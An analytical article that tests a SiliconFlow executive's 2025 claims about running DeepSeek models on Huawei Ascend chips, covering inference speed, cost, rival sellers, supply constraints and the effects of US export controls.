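In 2025, Yuan said that Chinese chips were reliable and easy to use for inference, that developers could not tell which chip a service was running on, and that the chips were cost-effective at large scale. In early June he added that SiliconFlow was still the only company selling access to DeepSeek's models on Chinese chips at large scale. Later evidence supports his claim that developers could not tell which chip they were using and, by late 2026, his claim about cost. His claim that SiliconFlow was the only large seller is doubtful.

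Yuan had reasons to be positive, since SiliconFlow was selling the service and Huawei owned part of SiliconFlow, but his claims were fairly modest. They concerned inference, and he seems to have said almost nothing in public about export controls or national self-sufficiency. A reporter for 36Kr, a Chinese technology news site, went further and wrote that the launch had ended all doubts about domestic chips. But in June 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, put the company's chips one generation behind American ones, according to a summary attached to Caixin Global's *Huawei founder says US chip ban won't hold China back* (2025).

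Yuan advised other Chinese companies to strengthen inference in their own products so that they could offer more powerful applications, Caixin Global reported on 12 February 2025. The Chinese word 推理 can mean either inference or the step-by-step reasoning of models like R1, so translations of such remarks can mislead. Caixin Global used it to mean inference.

### What developers could notice

On a well-tuned system, Yuan was right that developers could not tell the difference between Ascend and Nvidia chips. A developer who buys tokens sees the price, the quality of the answers and the speed. SiliconFlow charged the same as DeepSeek. In the CloudMatrix384 tests of 2025, R1's benchmark scores barely changed on Ascend chips, and each user received text about as fast as on Nvidia's.

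The Chinese chips may still be slower, because an operator can hide the difference from customers by giving each chip fewer conversations and renting more chips. DeepSeek reportedly found that an Ascend 910C delivered about 60% of an Nvidia H100's performance in inference, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS. At that ratio, a host needs five 910Cs to do the work of three H100s. The gap was 11% to 16% in the later CloudMatrix384 tests, so better software and faster links may have closed much of it.

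The best evidence for Yuan came from DeepSeek almost two years after the launch. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that Ascend 950 chips now handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. According to DeepSeek's figures in National Business Daily's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026), the median user waited 277 milliseconds for the first token and then received 138 tokens a second, with prompts that averaged 98,000 tokens.

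Caching explains much of the short wait. Science and Technology Daily's *DeepSeek再开源 国产算力再提速* (2026) reports that 97.2% of the input was already in DeepSeek's cache from earlier requests. That left about 2,800 new tokens to process in an average prompt. V4.1 Flash is from DeepSeek's cheaper line of models and runs on newer chips than SiliconFlow had, so its speed can't be compared directly with R1's in 2025. Still, at 138 tokens a second, customers have little reason to care who designed the chip.

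### Easy for customers, hard for engineers

Domestic chips were easy to use for people who bought tokens from SiliconFlow, because SiliconFlow had already done the difficult work. Engineers found them harder to use. CSIS cites a September 2024 *Financial Times* report in which Huawei's own employees found the Ascend product difficult, unstable and prone to crashing. Industry sources also told CSIS that DeepSeek expected Ascend chips and Huawei's CANN software to take years to become a viable alternative to Nvidia's.

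SiliconFlow agrees that the work is hard. Its engineers need about three months to adapt and tune its engine for domestic chips, according to its listing application. The company presents that speed as a strength, citing Frost & Sullivan's view that traditional cloud companies take much longer. Customers have more reason to pay a company like SiliconFlow when the chips are harder to use.

DeepSeek made it easier to adapt models to Ascend on 1 December 2026, when it published the code it uses to run models on the chips. Chu (2026), in *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*, describes earlier adaptation work as slow, with high barriers. Other companies still have a lot to build. A busy service needs parts that share the cache between machines, coordinate prefill with decode, and balance the load between copies of the model, and Zhong Xinlong of the CCID research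 institute told Science and Technology Daily that DeepSeek had not published all of them.

### Are the chips cost-effective?

Yuan's own company offers little support on cost. SiliconFlow made a gross loss in 2025, and its accounts do not separate Ascend from Nvidia.

DeepSeek's figures are more helpful. It reported revenue of 118 yuan per Ascend chip per hour at off-peak prices. In early 2025, an H800 rented for about 12 to 14 yuan an hour. An Ascend 950 could cost several times that and still pay for itself. But the 118 yuan is revenue, not profit, and few hosts have DeepSeek's steady traffic or its cache. The figures are good evidence that domestic chips could be cost-effective at scale by late 2026, but they do little to show that the chips already were when Yuan said so.

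*Domestic substitution in AI chips*, a comment from MERICS, a German institute that studies China, notes that the Chinese government offers energy subsidies to data centres that use domestic chips, which are less energy-efficient. The chips may therefore cost the country more than they cost the host.

### Was SiliconFlow the only large seller?

Other companies were also selling access to DeepSeek's models. On 11 February 2025, 凤凰网科技, iFeng's technology channel, reported that Infinigence, a rival start-up, was offering V3 and R1 through its cloud and adapting them to seven makes of domestic chip, including Ascend. By then, more than 30 Chinese cloud providers and nearly 20 chip companies had announced support for DeepSeek's models. Many of the chip companies, including MetaX, Biren and Loongson, had only announced compatibility (Zheng, 2025, *Chinese Chipmakers Race to Adapt Chips to DeepSeek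 Chatbot*). Luchen sold R1 on Ascend but had left the business by June.

Huawei Cloud poses the biggest problem for Yuan's claim because it was SiliconFlow's launch partner but also sells DeepSeek's models itself, through xDeepServe. Yuan may have counted only independent companies, or Huawei's own service may still have been small in June. He did not define "large-scale", and nobody can settle the question without a definition or the rivals' token counts.

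SiliconFlow does not repeat the claim in its listing application. There it claims only to have been first, and describes itself as "among the few" suppliers that run both foreign and domestic chips in large-scale production.

### Why inference is the easier case

Yuan bases his case for domestic chips on the difference between inference and training. Most large language models now have similar designs, so a company can adapt one inference engine to a chip and use it to serve many customers. Training requires more from the chip and its software, partly because researchers keep changing their models and methods.

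Xia Lixue, Infinigence's chief executive, told 凤凰网科技 that nearly all these models use the transformer design, so applications need far fewer operators than they once did, which weakens the advantage of Nvidia's CUDA software. Xia also called CUDA history "to some extent", which was premature in February 2025, when most Chinese models were still developed on Nvidia chips. Zhong adds that a model's parameters are relatively fixed during inference, so engineers can tune the software closely to one chip.

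Training also involves more work at each step. The chips run the model forwards, as in inference, then work backwards to calculate how to change each parameter. A common setup stores about 16 bytes per parameter for this, compared with one or two for inference. For a model of V3's size, that comes to almost 11 terabytes, not counting intermediate results. The chips must also stay synchronized for weeks, and a failure can send the whole run back to its last saved copy. When a machine fails during inference, the host can usually send customers' requests to other machines.

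DeepSeek's experience fits this account. According to CSIS, the company found Ascend chips unattractive for training. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. Inference is the easier case, but the same report says that in September 2025, seven months after SiliconFlow's launch, DeepSeek, the company that knew these models best, still ran most of its tokens on Western hardware.

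Chips that are good only for inference can still help with training. Zhong argues that companies that move their online services to domestic chips can then use their high-end chips to develop new models. CSIS described a similar split in 2025, with Nvidia chips used for training and Ascend chips for serving users. The benefit depends on how many high-end chips a company already has.

### DeepSeek-V4 and the shortage of chips

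DeepSeek worked closely with Huawei before releasing its V4 model in April 2026. On release day, Huawei said its whole line of Ascend supernodes (large clusters such as CloudMatrix384) was ready to run V4 for inference, Chow and Chen report in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*.

The software was ready before there were enough chips. DeepSeek warned that V4 would have throughput problems until the second half of the year, when Huawei would ship supernodes with its new Ascend 950PR chips at scale. According to *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices* (Gordon, 2026), DeepSeek also expected to cut the price of V4-Pro, the larger version, as production rose. At the time, it charged US$3.48 per million output tokens.

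Reports conflict on whether DeepSeek also trained V4 on Ascend chips. Gordon writes that DeepSeek said it did. Chow and Chen write that cutting-edge Chinese models still rely on advanced US chips for training, though they do not say this of V4 in particular. If V4 had been trained on Huawei's chips, the company would have had every reason to advertise it, but in Chow and Chen's account Huawei spoke only of inference. Training on Ascend is possible, but Gordon's brief mention is weak evidence for it.

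DeepSeek has not given up Nvidia either. The inference engine it published in October 2026 supports both Nvidia and Huawei chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek open-sources inference framework with support for Nvidia and Huawei chips* (2026).

### SiliconFlow's own chip mix

SiliconFlow says in its listing application that it too leases both international and domestic chips, so the supply of international ones is "not a critical bottleneck". It also says that some American companies' chips perform much better and are more adaptable, and warns that its suppliers may not get enough chips, especially the best ones.

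These statements are compatible and suggest that the company is spreading its risk, but they do not show that it can do without American chips. SiliconFlow does not say how much of its computing runs on each kind of chip. It also lists "abundant advanced computing resources" as an attraction of expanding abroad, which suggests that it finds them scarcer at home.

SiliconFlow has at least expanded beyond Huawei to other Chinese chips. In July 2025 it began offering Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on MetaX chips. It also reports generating more than 1,000 tokens a second with V3 on a Moore Threads chip, about half the speed it reports for R1 on CloudMatrix. As Bamboo Works notes, neutrality between chips is SiliconFlow's selling point, so the company gains from a market with many suppliers whether or not Chinese chips replace American ones.

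### How domestic is an Ascend chip?

Huawei designs the Ascend, but foreign companies made many of its most important parts. CSIS reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 2 million Ascend dies for Huawei's shell companies, in violation of US controls. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million and say that Huawei relied on this stockpile through 2024 and 2025. The chips that ran V3 and R1 in February 2025 may well have come from Taiwan.

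Huawei's Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, had trouble making good dies. CSIS's sources said that only about 16 of the roughly 80 dies on each silicon wafer worked fully, a yield of 20%. The *Financial Times* reported 40%, which CSIS's sources disputed. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues no longer expected SMIC to be the main obstacle, because it was adding capacity quickly.

They pointed instead to high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory beside the processor. The US announced controls on this memory on 2 December 2024 and gave companies until the end of the month to comply fully. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between the announcement and the deadline. Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They forecast that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025, but that Chinese-made memory would be enough for only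 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026.

CSIS had been much more optimistic about Huawei's output earlier that year, when it expected China to have millions of Ascends within a year or two. DeepSeek's shortage in April 2026 fits the more cautious forecast better, although a new chip often starts in short supply. The live traffic on Ascend 950s in December shows that Huawei got the new chips into service, but not how many it made.

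Competition for factories has also grown. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the Chinese chip industry, said in a 2026 Differentiated Understanding podcast (*Paul Triolo on Chinese labs makings chips, SMIC, Huawei*) that Huawei, a group of chip start-ups and the large internet companies all want SMIC's most advanced production lines. He had heard that SMIC cut one start-up's allocation after a larger company offered more money. He also expected SMIC to add a lot of capacity within six months, perhaps doubling it.

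Huawei also started far behind. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues estimated that the US had more than 70% of the world's deployed computing power. By their count, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, while Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China alone, according to CSIS. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, concluded that Chinese hardware was catching up but still faced major bottlenecks.

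### What did the export controls achieve?

One view is that the controls backfired by giving Chinese chip companies customers they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia. Rui Ma, founder of the newsletter Tech Buzz China, said the controls had created a protected market for high-end chips in China, according to DW (2025). Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chip development sped up as the controls tightened. SiliconFlow is a small example, since it turned to Ascend when it couldn't get enough Nvidia machines at a price it would pay.

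The correlation doesn't prove that the controls started the process. According to CSIS, Huawei was planning to have an AI chip made at TSMC in 2020, and Beijing was already ordering government agencies to remove foreign technology. The US cut Huawei off from TSMC that year, which helped Nvidia in China. Without any controls, Huawei would have faced more competition but would also have had access to a better factory.

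CSIS disagrees and argues that the export controls have slowed China down. It says American companies were pursuing efficiency too, so scarcity does not explain DeepSeek's methods. It also points out that Nvidia could not meet demand, so chips kept out of China went to other customers, mostly American. Its strongest evidence is a July 2024 statement by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that money had never been the company's problem and that the problem was bans on advanced chips.

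Patel and colleagues calculate that with enough memory for every die, Huawei could have made more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 instead of about 300,000. They favour strict export controls, and their calculation assumes that only the limits on memory are lifted. If the US had also dropped its limits on Nvidia's sales to China, Chinese companies might not have wanted 5 million Ascends.

Separating the different controls resolves much of the disagreement. Limits on Nvidia's sales increase demand for Chinese chips, while limits on factory equipment and memory restrict how many Huawei can make. Together, these effects would produce roughly what DeepSeek encountered in 2026: good software for Ascend, a strong desire to use it, and too few chips.

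Washington has since loosened its limits on chip sales to China. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China its H200, which is about 18 months behind its best chip, according to DW. That could have reduced demand for Ascends, but MERICS describes a systematic push by Beijing to make Chinese companies "use domestic" chips, even though those chips were worse and scarcer than Western ones.
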